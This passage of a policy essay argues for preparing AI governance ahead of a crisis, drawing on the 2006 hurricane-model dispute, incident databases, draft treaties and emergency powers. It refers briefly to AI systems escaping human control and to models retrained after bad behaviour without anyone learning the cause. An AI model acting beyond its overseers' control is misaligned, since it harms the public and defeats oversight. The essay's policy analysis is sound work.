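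Broad duties create more uncertainty for companies and may let a weak regulator accept almost any evidence. The list of approved tests therefore has to be specific, and each entry should lapse on a fixed date unless reviewers approve it again. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, agents will be able to handle tasks 64 times as long by the end of a two-year review cycle. Yearly review would cut that to eight times. Mengesha and colleagues would also reopen plans whenever agreed warning signs appear, which suits a field that advances unevenly.

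An expiry date does little if nobody has an alternative method, as Congress's repeated renewals of its temporary terrorism insurance programme suggest. Reviewers should have to compare each expiring method with at least one rival, so a review date works best when a second method is available.

### The 2006 dispute, run again

In December 2005 A.M. Best began using RMS's five-year rate of about 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year in place of the long-run rate of 1.7. The agency could instead have required every insurer to report its estimated losses under both rates until the end of 2010, and weighted them equally because nobody could yet tell which rate was better.

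For the four-storm insurer, the average annual loss was $0.61 billion on the long-run rates and $0.81 billion on the five-year rates. An equal blend of the two is $0.71 billion, which would have raised the estimate by 16% instead of 33%. At the end of 2010, the agency would have counted the landfalls and changed the weights to match.

| Landfalls, 2006 to 2010 | Weight on the long-run rates | Average annual loss from 2011 |
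|---|---|---|
| 4 (what happened) | 76% | $0.66bn |
| 9 | 52% | $0.70bn |
| 14 | 28% | $0.75bn |

The procedure does not assume that the long-run average is right. It would have raised the estimate if hurricanes had been frequent. The procedure would also have made every insurer apply a reduction like the one many users ignored in 2009.

Reporting both rates would not have ended the dispute. Florida's prices would still have jumped, because reinsurance was scarce after Hurricane Katrina and reinsurers could raise prices regardless of what A.M. Best required. Both rates also came from the same storm record and differed only in which years counted most. Reporting both would have exposed that judgment, but it would not have corrected any error in the record. It would, though, have let the agency rely less on the opinions of four scientists.

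### Shared records of what went wrong

Poor building data made the catastrophe models' estimates unreliable in 2004 and 2005, and cyber insurers were slow to pool their claims data. AI developers hold most of the evidence about AI failures and have commercial reasons not to share it.

Reports are useful only if someone finds the cause. *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI with aviation, where investigators examine every crash in depth and fatal accidents occur less than once in twenty million flight hours. It argues that AI developers usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without learning why it happened. A shared database should therefore record what investigators examined as well as what went wrong. It should also include near misses, which nuclear regulators studied because they lacked meltdowns to learn from.

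California already requires developers to report serious incidents, and Trout and colleagues want a shared database for insurers. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Leicht wants more spending on tracing AI's role in crimes and accidents, because lawmakers will have stopped paying attention by the time a two-year investigation ends.

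The main risk to developers is that a frank report could help someone sue them. Lawmakers could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence while still letting victims demand the underlying records. Developers would probably report more under such a rule, but it would not help with companies that never investigate.

### Drafts and emergency plans

Florida took three years after Hurricane Andrew to set up its review of catastrophe models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so governments that start after dangerous AI abilities arrive will be too late.

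Chatham House recommends draft treaties that governments can adopt quickly. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators. American officials had a full draft ready years before countries agreed to the amendment. No disaster prompted that agreement, so it shows that a draft can be prepared years before governments are willing to act, but not that a crisis makes them willing.

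According to Chatham House, a good draft fixes its scope and main duties, has separate parts that governments can match to the event, and relies on existing enforcement bodies. Countries also need a common trigger. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that causes dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which roughly matches both California's law and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. If the United States and China negotiated an agreement, they would at least not have to begin by arguing over how large a catastrophe must be.

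Emergency plans cover the first hours of a disaster. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and they recommend agreed definitions, escalation procedures and regular drills. Gruetzemacher (2026) separates the immediate containment of such a system from the longer work of making infrastructure and institutions able to withstand it. Governments also need legal powers to demand data or temporarily restrict a system. Chatham House proposes that these powers take effect automatically when preset conditions are met, and that courts be able to review their use.

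Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to decide which preparations to make first. They consider four kinds of crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Within each, they pick scenarios that differ as much as possible, for example in whether anyone intended the harm. They then list actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model or calling in foreign partners. For each action, they ask whether it applies, whether officials could do it in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it.

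In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 actions. Officials could rarely take an action in time without preparing for it. Existing agencies could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis, but loss of control was harder, and one such scenario needed 12 of the 13 actions. The team went no further because it lacked staff time. With eight scenarios for each of four kinds of crisis, the full exercise has 2,080 combinations of action and scenario. At fifteen minutes each, one person would need 520 hours, about a quarter of a working year. Any government could spare that time, even with several people rating each combination.

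### Preparing the wrong thing

Preparing early may lock in a poor method. After earlier disasters, being ready seemed to matter more than being accurate in deciding which method was adopted. A group that drafts a post-disaster law around today's biology tests could be choosing a method for decades based on very little evidence.

Governments have prepared for the wrong disaster before. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues report that the resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. Of 15 scenarios that the US government used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism. Leicht gives the example of the Maginot Line, which France finished in 1938 to stop an attack like those of the First World War. German forces went around it two years later. Leicht expects only one chance to build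 such defences for AI, because after the first shock politicians will take positions and pass laws that later shocks may not undo.

The objection is strongest against drafts that name a particular test. But waiting would not leave the choice of method open, since California and the European Union already use training computation and capability tests in their rules. If nobody prepares an alternative, a government in a hurry will probably extend the use of those measures.

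Much of the preparation does not depend on which risk method is chosen. Incident records, access for reviewers and emergency powers would help after a fault in a popular model, an AI-assisted attack or damage by agents. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies tested. The ranking is tentative, because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only a fifth of the list, but it suggests that a government could start on those two before deciding how dangerous AI is.

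Governments could therefore put the reporting duties, access and powers into law now and leave the choice of test to a schedule that expires. The schedule should list at least two methods that rely on different evidence, including one the companies did not design. Reviewers might still renew a poor test out of habit, but they would have a rival method and a record of both methods' past estimates to compare.
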